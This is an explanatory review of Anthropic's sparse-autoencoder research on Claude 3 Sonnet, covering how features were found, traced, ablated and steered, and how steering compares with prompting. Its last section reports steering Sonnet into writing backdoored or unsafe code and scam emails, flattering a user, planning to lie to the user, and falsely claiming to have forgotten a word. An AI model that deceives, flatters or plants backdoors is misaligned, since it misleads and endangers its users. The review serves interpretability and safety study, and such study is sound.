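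Heap and colleagues stress that a high average score doesn't prove an autoencoder has found learned features, though they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find them. The individual investigations of Sonnet's features are much stronger evidence. We wouldn't expect a random network to represent the Golden Gate Bridge's English name, its Chinese name and a photograph of it along the same direction. A feature for particular tokens also couldn't distinguish two programs that differ only in which function `bar` calls. But Anthropic's team did only a few such investigations, all on features it chose.

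Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the autoencoder partly random instead of the model. In one version, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction throughout training. On Gemma 2 2B, this version's features scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder's. Guessing would score 0.5.

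The result is less damning than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have changed a lot. It can have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of Gemma's size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and when the team fixed it at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

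They also trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, slightly more than the minimum reported for Sonnet. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, much as Sonnet's dictionaries had features for common chemical elements but not for rare ones.

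## Finding the features that matter for a given prompt

Reading the labels of all 11.7 million live features in the 34M dictionary, at one per second without a break, would take more than four months. Looking only at the features active on a given prompt shortens the list, but a 15-token prompt with 200 active features per token still produces 3,000 activations, many of them from features for punctuation, grammar or particular words. Templeton and colleagues therefore used four methods to search for relevant features. Automatically written labels made all four much faster by showing roughly what each feature responds to.

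### Four ways to search

The team's main method was to write a prompt about a concept and look at the features that fired most strongly on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were features for:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke"
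5. the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

A single prompt works less well when the strongest features concern its wording. The second method uses a set of prompts and keeps only the features that fire on all of them. The team often added "negative" prompts and dropped any feature that fired on those. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, including a range of texts about AIs pretending to be good.

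Negative examples mattered most for images, because some features fire strongly on many pictures regardless of content. After the team removed the features that fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature ranked first for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The next two features were for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and the fourth was for landmarks and nature trails.

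Requiring a feature to fire on every positive prompt can discard useful features, because many features miss some of the texts that fit their labels. A feature that fires on 80% of texts about its concept has only an 11% chance of firing on all of ten independent prompts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic later ran into this problem with a different kind of dictionary in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, although the dictionary had many features that promote particular words. The Sonnet team mostly used a handful of prompts at a time, which makes the search less likely to discard a useful feature but more likely to let an irrelevant one through.

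The third method is to take a known feature and look at its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, as the team did with the San Francisco features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. This can uncover features that nobody would have thought to write a prompt for, but only ones close to a feature already found.

The fourth method, attribution, estimates how much a feature affects Sonnet's choice of next word. The earlier methods don't show this, since a feature can fire strongly and have almost no effect on the output. When the team asked Sonnet to execute code containing a function that adds numbers, the addition feature was among the ten with the strongest attributions.

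### Attribution and ablation

The most direct way to measure a feature's effect is ablation. Researchers set the feature to zero at one token, let the model continue, and record how its output changes. This takes a separate run for each active feature at each token, or 3,000 runs for the prompt imagined above. Attribution estimates all 3,000 effects from one gradient calculation of the kind used to train models.

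Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The team takes the difference between the logit of the answer it wants to explain and the logit of an alternative, or the average logit of all tokens. Let g be the gradient of this difference with respect to the residual stream at one token, meaning the rate at which the difference changes as each coordinate of the stream changes. The attribution of feature i is then

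aᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

where aᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1. Ablation subtracts aᵢdᵢ from the stream, so if the rest of the model were linear, the difference would fall by exactly this amount.

For example, a feature with an activation of 8 and a g · d of 0.25 has an attribution of 2. If the right answer leads the alternative by 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely, removing the feature should cut the lead to 1, or about 2.7 times as likely.

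The rest of the model isn't linear, so the estimate can be badly wrong. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, are one source of error. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores differ by 5, entirely because of one feature. The head then gives 99.3% of its attention to the higher-scoring token. Ablating the feature would reduce this to 50%, but small changes in the scores barely affect the attention near 99.3%, so the gradient-based estimate is a fall of only about 3 percentage points. Templeton and colleagues note that a refined method, AtP*, adjusts for this.

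Because of such errors, the team often used attribution only to shortlist features, which it then ablated. For two prompts, the team ablated every active feature, which allowed a full comparison of the two methods.

### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

One of the two was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Sonnet correctly completes it with "Sacramento". To get there by reasoning, it would have to identify where Bryant played, which state that is in, and what the state's capital is. The team measured each feature's effect on the logit of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the capital that Sonnet considered the next most likely among those that are a single token. The five features with the largest ablation effects were:

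- Kobe Bryant (1M/391411)
- California (1M/81163), which fires most strongly on text that follows a mention of the state
- capitals (1M/201767)
- Los Angeles (1M/980087), whose top examples include local phone numbers
- the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team (1M/447200)

Ranking by attribution gave the same five features in a slightly different order. The prompt doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so Sonnet must have supplied them from what it learned about Bryant in training.

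The capitals feature is on the list even though Sacramento and Albany are both capitals, which might suggest that it raises both logits equally and leaves their difference unchanged. A plausible explanation is that later layers combine "capital" with "California", so removing either one lowers the Sacramento logit in particular.

Someone who ranked features by activation would probably have missed the most interesting ones. Across the prompt, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, the California feature was 97th and the Los Angeles feature was 162nd. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features.

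To check whether these features had a specific role in the answer or were simply associated with Bryant, the researchers changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of the team he played for. The expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. Since both prompts name the same player, this is good evidence that the ranking depends on the question.

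The second prompt was simpler: "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The team compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. Attribution and ablation both ranked two features highest, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness feature was active on "John feels", before Sonnet produced the word "sad". Apart from features that fire on the start of any text, the most active feature was also the one for wanting to be alone, but the next two only detected "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and the word "alone", respectively.

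Across the two prompts, the correlation with the effect of ablation was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation. A linear prediction from attribution would therefore explain about two thirds of the variation in ablation effects, compared with about 1% for activation. However, two prompts are too few to show how reliable attribution is in general.

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With other alternative answers, both methods sometimes found features broadly related to trivia questions or geography. The team suspected that these features lead Sonnet to name a city rather than finish the sentence with something true but useless, such as "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball". Looking only at the middle layer can also miss steps that Sonnet carries out in earlier or later layers.

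A ranked list from one layer also doesn't show how the features are connected. Sonnet might go from Bryant to the Lakers, then to Los Angeles and California, or it might retrieve all three directly from Bryant's name. The same five features could top the list in either case.

### From one layer to circuits

Anthropic addressed both problems in March 2025 with circuit tracing, a method that covers all the layers of a model and estimates how features affect one another and the output.

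Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders because training a sparse autoencoder at every layer would not have been enough to trace how one feature affects the next. The model's neurons lie between any two layers' features, and their response to one feature depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder imitates a layer of neurons, so researchers can replace the neurons with its features and follow the effects from feature to feature. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had already traced features back through a model this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

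Anthropic's version is a *cross-layer* transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's neurons and those of every later layer, so a feature that the model spreads over several layers needs to appear only once. The procedure for a single prompt is:

1. Replace the model's neurons with transcoder features. Add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the output exactly matches the original model's.
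2. Calculate the effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output. As in 2024, this is the activation of the first feature multiplied by a gradient term. But since the connections between features are now linear, the effects on a feature add up exactly to its total input.
3. Remove the features and connections that contribute little. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
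4. Group related features by hand, and test the resulting "attribution graph" by changing those features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. Their introductory example closely resembles the Bryant prompt: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that prompt the model to name a capital barely changed.

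The team then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the Bryant ranking, because it shows that the rest of the model uses the state as a replaceable step in the calculation.

A broader test also supported the ranking method. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's total influence through all paths in the graph predicted the effect of ablating it significantly better than its activation did. Total influence was also a better predictor than the feature's direct effect on the output alone.

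But Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. There are several reasons why a graph can fail:

- Attention patterns are fixed, so the graph can't explain why the model attends to one token over another. When Haiku correctly picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right.
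- Error terms have no interpretation. For a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, they made up almost all of the graph on the scrambled words, so the team could not trace the refusal back to its source.
- The replacement may work differently from the original. When the team made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over further layers.
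- Inactive features don't appear, even if their silence explains the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for familiar people suppress. Anthropic found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", much as the Sonnet team had used positive and negative prompts.

The Sonnet method has the last problem as well, because a feature with an activation of zero always has an attribution of zero.

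By 2026, circuit tracing had spread well beyond Anthropic. The open-source library circuit-tracer computes the graphs, and the website Neuronpedia displays them for selected models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used that library, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced another library. Training a transcoder is affordable for many research groups, at least for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that process both images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extended it to an image generator.

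Both extensions still hold attention patterns fixed for each prompt, so they share one of the method's main limitations. The work also remains partly manual. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features with less human labour.

Researchers also disagree about whether circuit tracing needs a learned dictionary. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, cross-layer transcoders gave better results than neurons. But Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that circuits built from neurons can be just as sparse, which suggests that researchers could trace the circuits behind some behaviours without training a dictionary.

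## Changing the model's behaviour through one feature

Ablation switches off a feature that is already active. Templeton and colleagues also switched on features that would normally be inactive in a conversation. This tests the second of their two claims about a label, that changing the feature changes Sonnet's behaviour in a way that fits the label. They call the method feature steering, and do it by "clamping" a feature, which means holding it at a chosen value while the model runs.

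### How clamping works

For each token, the procedure is:

1. Run Sonnet up to the middle layer and record the activation vector x.
2. Run the autoencoder on x to get the feature activations and the reconstruction error e.
3. Set one feature to the chosen value c, leave the others alone, and rebuild the vector.
4. Add e back and let the later layers continue from the result.

The team clamped the feature at every token, which affects both how Sonnet processes the user's message and how it writes the reply.

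As in the previous section, let aᵢ be the activation of feature i and dᵢ its direction, scaled to length 1. Then

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

Clamping feature i replaces aᵢdᵢ with c dᵢ and changes nothing else, so

new x = x + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

The constant b, the other features and the error all cancel, so researchers need only a feature's direction and current activation to steer with it. Steering can therefore work well even if the rest of the dictionary reconstructs x badly, and a successful demonstration provides little evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

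Many later studies simply add a fixed vector, c dᵢ, to every activation. This is identical to clamping when the feature is inactive. If the feature already has an activation of 15 and c is 20, clamping adds only 5 dᵢ, while the simpler method adds 20 dᵢ. The two methods may often differ in this way once the model has started writing about the concept.

Setting c to zero is the same as ablating the feature. The team also used negative values, which the encoder never produces. A negative clamp pushes x in the opposite direction.

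### How large the change is

Templeton and colleagues give clamp values as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the training data, so "10×" means ten times that maximum.

An example with invented numbers shows how big a change this is. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical activation has length 64, and a feature with a maximum of 20 is inactive and at right angles to the current activation. Clamping the feature to 10× its maximum adds a vector of length 200, about three times as long as the activation, and the result has length √(64² + 200²), or about 210.

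Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. If Sonnet does this too, the later layers receive the original content at only 64/210, or 30%, of its usual strength:

| Clamp | Length added | New length | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20 | 67 | 95% |
| 3× | 60 | 88 | 73% |
| 5× | 100 | 119 | 54% |
| 10× | 200 | 210 | 30% |
| 100× | 2,000 | 2,001 | 3% |

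The team typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the value that produced interesting behaviour varied by feature. At around 100 times the maximum, positive or negative, Sonnet usually produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. In the example, almost nothing of the original text would be left at that strength.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature beyond its natural range to change the model's behaviour. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time. A mention of the Golden Gate Bridge normally activates several related features too, so a clamp on the bridge feature alone has to make up for the missing ones. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess. Clamping beyond the natural range also means that the demonstrations show what a feature does at strengths that no text in the training data produced.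 Its role at ordinary strengths could be weaker or different.

### What the clamps did to Sonnet

When the team clamped the bridge feature to 10×, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped the transit feature to 5×, it mentioned a bridge in a reply that otherwise would not have contained one. The team had labelled both features by looking at texts that activate them, then tested the labels on texts that don't, so the labels did not guarantee these results.

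Still, both effects could come from features that merely make certain words more likely. The two programming features provide a harder test.

The team first gave Sonnet a correct Python function that adds two numbers, followed by a call to `add(1, 2)`. With the code error feature at 3×, Sonnet invented an error message to the effect that Python cannot add one integer to another. The team removed a real person's name from the message before publication.

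Next, the team used the function with the misspelt `rihgt`. Normally, Sonnet predicts the error message that Python would print. With the feature at −5×, it predicted the output 3, as if the code were correct. When the team added `>>>`, Python's prompt for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the whole function without the misspelling. Templeton and colleagues warn that this rewriting depends on the details of the prompt.

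None of these outputs is conclusive by itself. Any disturbance that made Sonnet process the code less accurately might have made it miss the misspelling, and a fresh copy of such a common function would probably be correct anyway. It's more convincing that the team could produce errors where there were none by pushing one feature one way, and remove them by pushing it the other way.

The addition feature gave the clearest result. The team defined a function that multiplies two numbers and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Normally, Sonnet answered 2 and explained the multiplication correctly. With the feature clamped at 5×, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. Sonnet added the right inputs correctly and gave an explanation that matched its answer, which would not happen if the feature only made words like "plus" more likely. The clamp seems to have changed one step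 of the calculation and left the others working.

These are single, selected examples, and Templeton and colleagues give no success rate. They say they wanted to show that features have the expected effects, rather than to develop the best way to steer a model. They also steered features linked to harm, such as one for scam emails.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, the same week as the paper, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anyone could chat with it on Anthropic's website for 24 hours. Anthropic described some typical replies. Asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge.

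Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to role-play, in the conversation or in a hidden instruction, and had not trained it on new data. It called the demo a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise in that it moved every activation along a single known direction, but it was probably not small. The announcement doesn't give the clamp value, but if it was close to the 10× used in the paper, the added vector may have been longer than the activations.

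The public chose the demo's prompts, so the effect could not depend on a few that the researchers had picked, as it might have in the paper's examples. The demo was also easy for people with no technical background to understand.

Golden Gate Claude was much weaker evidence that steering is useful. Telling the model to talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge would produce similar conversations, so the replies alone can't show that steering does anything prompting can't. The bridge is also an unusually concrete subject, and a test of one feature out of millions is little evidence of how well the others work. Anthropic wrote that the same techniques could change the strength of safety-related features and might, with more research, make models safer. Developers would then need to change one tendency without altering the rest of the model's behaviour, but Golden Gate Claude brought up the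 bridge in reply to most questions, even when it was irrelevant.

### Steering vectors made from a few examples

Researchers could steer models before sparse autoencoders existed. A common method is to average a model's activations on texts that contain a concept, then subtract the average on texts that don't. The difference is a "steering vector" that researchers can add to the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with steering with their features in seven cases.

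In each case, they had already steered Sonnet successfully with a feature they found using only one or two example texts. They made the steering vector from the last-token activations on those same examples and adjusted its strength by hand until the output changed but still made sense.

The vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the feature steered Sonnet usefully.

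The comparison favours the features in two ways. First, the team included only cases in which feature steering had worked, so it would have left out any concept that the vector could steer and the feature couldn't. Second, one or two examples are very few for the older method, because the difference between two texts reflects everything that varies between them, including length and wording. Suppose the concept contributes a vector of length 10 and the irrelevant differences contribute one of length 60, at right angles to it. The steering vector then has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the concept's direction. If researchers average over 72 pairs whose irrelevant differences are independent, those differences shrink to a length of about 7 and the similarity rises to 0.82.

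Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do as well or better when more examples are available. They write that features are mainly valuable for revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. After training a dictionary once, researchers can find a feature with a prompt or two, without building a dataset for each concept.

### Side effects in Sonnet

Anthropic's first systematic test, *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), measured how steering with each of 29 features related to social bias and politics affected Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers varied the strength from −20 to 20, apparently in the same units as *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and added a fixed amount at each token.

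The first finding is that steering between −5 and 5 made little difference to general ability, measured by accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The limits were about the same for nearly all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The clamps on the code error and addition features fall within this range, but the clamp that made Sonnet identify as a bridge is well outside it.

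Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example of this decline in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked Sonnet to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature for gender bias awareness set to 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and added a note on the proportion of women in nursing. At 12, it wrote about women in primary school teaching instead of completing the sentence.

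Inside the safe range, many features had the expected effect. Moving a "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47. But other effects were hard to predict from the labels:

- The gender bias awareness feature *raised* the measured gender bias by 10%. It also raised age bias by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily fire on texts about age.
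- The pro-life feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points. A feature for immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 4.

Researchers may know that a feature fires on discussions of gender bias without knowing whether turning it up will make the model avoid stereotypes or bring them up more often. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason why the texts that activate a feature should match its effect on the output.

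The second result may have less to do with features. When Durmus and colleagues used written instructions instead, Sonnet gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to generally support abortion rights, and 51% of the time when told to generally oppose abortion. These opinions often appear together in what people write, so a model that has learned the association will probably show it however researchers bring up the first opinion. Instructions were also at least as powerful as features, moving the share of anti-abortion answers from 13% to 83%, although the instruction to oppose abortion "strongly" had less effect than the milder one.

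The most promising features were one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Turning up either tended to lower all nine kinds of social bias in the test. For example, with the multiple-perspectives feature set to 5, the age bias score was 17% lower than without steering, and accuracy on the bias questions stayed about the same. Steering with a feature for *political* neutrality moved the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, but this doesn't show that the model became more balanced, because picking between two answers at random would also give 50%.

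The study covered only 29 features, and its accuracy estimates were noisy because the researchers sampled ten answers per question. They suggested that adding a large vector may put the model into "ungrammatical" internal states. They proposed gentler methods, such as scaling a feature only where it is already active or changing it only when a second feature fires.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), a team outside Anthropic, found a similar drawback in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, they steered the model towards refusing harmful requests. It also refused more harmless ones, and its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning fell. Excessive refusal does not explain the lower scores, since the model never refused a test question. The team notes that developers can choose a clamp value that balances the benefit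 against the damage, but doesn't offer a way to avoid it.

### Features against prompting and finetuning

None of these studies properly compared features with the alternatives. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a larger scale in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the labels of publicly available dictionaries. They used each method to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

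A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question would therefore score zero. For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

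The main methods were:

- **Prompting:** another language model writes an instruction that asks for the concept.
- **LoReFT and LoRA:** two ways of finetuning a model by training a small number of extra weights.
- **ReFT-r1:** a new method by Wu and colleagues that learns one direction from labelled examples, training it both to detect the concept and to produce it.
- **Difference in means:** the older steering vector, but made from 144 examples instead of a handful.

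| Method | Average score | Win rate against dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 95% |
| LoReFT | 0.74 | 89% |
| LoRA | 0.62 | 83% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.54 | 82% |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 59% |
| Dictionary features | 0.17 | – |

Dictionary features did badly. The older method, difference in means, beat them, though on only 59% of concepts. This reverses Anthropic's few-shot comparison, as one would expect if the older method had mainly lacked examples there. With every method that steers through activations, the model followed instructions less well as the researchers increased the steering strength.

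The benchmark tests the labels along with the features, which is one reason to treat the low scores with caution. The public labels came from an automated process that tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. If a feature's label is wrong, steering towards the label will fail even if the feature has a clear effect. Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the low scores. The test is still fair for most practical purposes, because developers usually start with a behaviour they want and must rely on labels to find the feature.

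Better labels may not be enough, either. Wu and colleagues also used the 144 examples to choose, for each concept, the feature that best detected it. These features ranked a text with the concept above one without it 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the original features. But steering with them worked slightly worse, with an average score of 0.16.

### Choosing features by their effect

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features to steer with. They distinguish *input* features, which activate on particular words, from *output* features, which make the model produce particular words. Researchers usually pick features by what activates them, which favours input features.

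To tell the two apart, Arad and colleagues first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would favour if the model converted it straight into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with the feature turned up, and take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. They calculate

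(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

and subtract its value without steering. This takes only a run or two per feature and no examples of the concept.

Two features in Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. One fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up eventually made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other has an output score of 0.81 and makes the word "hair" more likely. When this feature was turned up to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored highly on both measures.

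Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B and removed features with a low output score. The table combines their results with those of Wu and colleagues:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Features, repeated without the filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
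| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain appeared when they repeated the test without the filter. They suggest the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. If the same method can score 0.14 in one run and 0.39 in another, small differences between methods in this benchmark don't mean much.

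The filter also appears to make the task easier. It discards every concept whose feature has a low output score, whereas the other methods were tested on all 500. A developer who needs to steer towards a discarded concept gains nothing from a higher average over the rest. At layer 20, the filter still nearly doubled the score, so choosing features by their effect clearly helps. But even the filtered features scored only about half as high as prompting.

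In Gemma 2, features in early layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third of the model tended to have high output scores. Both scores were low in the middle layers. Anthropic trained its dictionaries on the middle of Sonnet, so by this measure its features should be poor for steering. The team's steering examples may be exceptions, since it selected them. The output score may also miss the effects of abstract features, because it measures whether a feature promotes particular words. The addition feature causes later layers to add whatever numbers are in the prompt, rather than directly promoting the answer "3".

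Across several tasks and steering methods, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the common practice of keeping the few features whose activations correlate most closely with a behaviour was not the best choice. Features whose directions resembled that of a classifier trained to detect the behaviour often steered about as well as the most correlated ones. Feature splitting could explain this, since steering with only the most correlated features may leave out part of a concept. The result also fits Templeton and colleagues' guess about why a single feature needs such extreme values, and raising several related features together might allow a smaller increase in each.

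Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how strong that push must be without running the model. They measured how crowded the dictionary is around each feature's direction and how similar its closest neighbours are. The rank correlation between these measures and the strength needed for a fixed effect was up to 0.55 in absolute value, which is useful for screening features but far from precise. In dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, the measures predicted whether a feature could steer the model at all, but not how much strength the responsive features needed.

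The predictions were weaker in the deep layers of both models Khan and colleagues studied, where steering often needed more strength than they allowed. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that the best features for steering are in later layers. The two teams used different models and measures, so both could be right. A late feature may have a clear effect on the next word but need strong steering to produce it, because fewer layers remain to amplify the change.

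## The features linked to harm, and what was claimed for them

Templeton and colleagues steered Sonnet with features linked to harm as well as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They list about 90 features that they consider relevant to safety, meaning that each is plausibly linked to a way an AI system could cause harm. The subjects range from racist claims about crime to nerve agents. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions in the list, so these are no more reliable than other automatic labels.

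### What the features fire on and what they do

The table shows the main features the team steered with. Strengths are multiples of each feature's highest activation on the training data.

| Feature | Fires on | Clamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code (1M/570621) | Security flaws in code; pictures of people getting past security measures | 5× | Sonnet wrote a program with a memory bug |
| Backdoors (34M/1385669) | Discussions of backdoors; pictures of hidden cameras | Not stated | It wrote code that secretly accepts outside input |
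| Gender bias awareness (34M/24442848) | Text about the share of men and women in various jobs | 5× | It called a nurse "she" and explained that most nurses have been women |
| Hatred and slurs | Hateful text | 20× | It alternated between racist abuse and self-hatred |
| Sycophantic praise (1M/847723) | Extravagant compliments | 5× | It called a user an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy (1M/268551) | Secret operations, anonymity | 5× | It planned to lie to the user |
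| Scam emails (34M/15460472) | Scam and spam emails | 10× | It wrote an email asking for $1,000,000 |

The memory bug shows how specific the effects could be. The program had to copy the text "Hello, World!", which has 13 characters, and C needs one more byte to mark the end. Without steering, Sonnet reserved 14 bytes. With the unsafe code feature clamped, it reserved 13, copied 14 bytes into that space and never released the memory. The rest of the program was normal, so the clamp didn't simply make Sonnet worse at writing C. The backdoor was less subtle, since Sonnet named one of its variables `socket_backdoor`.

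In the sycophancy example, a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replies that the saying is old. With the praise feature clamped, it predicts that the user's words will enter "the annals of history".

The hatred result is harder to interpret. The team set the feature to twenty times its maximum activation, double the highest value they usually tried. Between passages of abuse, Sonnet called itself a "deplorable bot" that should be removed from the internet. Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving and wrote that it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had finetuned Sonnet to condemn hateful text, so condemnation was likely to follow once such text appeared in the conversation. Templeton and colleagues also stress that the result doesn't mean Sonnet would say racist things in normal use.

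Some features have labels that sound more alarming than the texts that activate them. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when an AI that has behaved well turns against people once it is strong enough. Sonnet has a feature with that label (34M/29589962), but its published top examples are about companies that add advertising once they dominate a market, prosecutors who break their word and a woman who might run off. A feature for "biding time" (34M/24580545) fires on film dialogue about waiting for revenge. Both seem to be features for familiar human behaviour. They could also fire when an AI plans something similar, but the examples don't show that.

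A feature that fires on harmful text can also help to prevent harm. When a user asks how to make an illegal drug, Sonnet begins its reply with "I cannot". The team used attribution to find which features favoured "cannot", and the top one fires on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Removing that feature might make Sonnet less likely to refuse. In its announcement of the work, Anthropic presumed that the scam email feature helps Sonnet recognise scams and warn users about them. The same feature may therefore be active both when the model writes a scam and when it warns someone about one, and a monitoring system would need to distinguish the two cases.

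The team reports features related to biological weapons but no steering experiments with them. The labels of at least five features in the list mention such weapons, and two more features concern engineered viruses. Someone who wanted to block this subject would have to find all of these features, along with any that the dictionaries missed.

### Asking Sonnet to forget a word

The team's one case study of deception uses a prompt that reliably produces a false reply from Sonnet. The user asks it to "forget" a word, and Sonnet replies that it has. But it can't forget the word, because the whole conversation remains in its input.

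The procedure was short:

1. Look at the features active just before Sonnet's final reply. One of them was 1M/284095, the inner conflict feature, which fires on text about dilemmas and divided feelings.
2. Clamp this feature at twice its maximum before the final reply. Sonnet then reveals the word and explains that it can't actually forget information.
3. Clamp a feature for openness and honesty (1M/560566) instead. This is also enough to produce an accurate reply.

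Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that the inner conflict feature would be active. This illustrates the advantage they claim for dictionaries over older methods. Researchers must choose a concept before they can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects that concept in the activations, and few would have collected examples of inner conflict to study a false claim about forgetting. The team also looked at the texts that most activated the steering vectors it had built from a few examples, but couldn't interpret any of the vectors from those texts.

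The experiment shows that changing one feature can turn a false reply into a true one. The clamp probably didn't work by disrupting the model, since Anthropic later found that clamping this mildly caused little loss of general accuracy.

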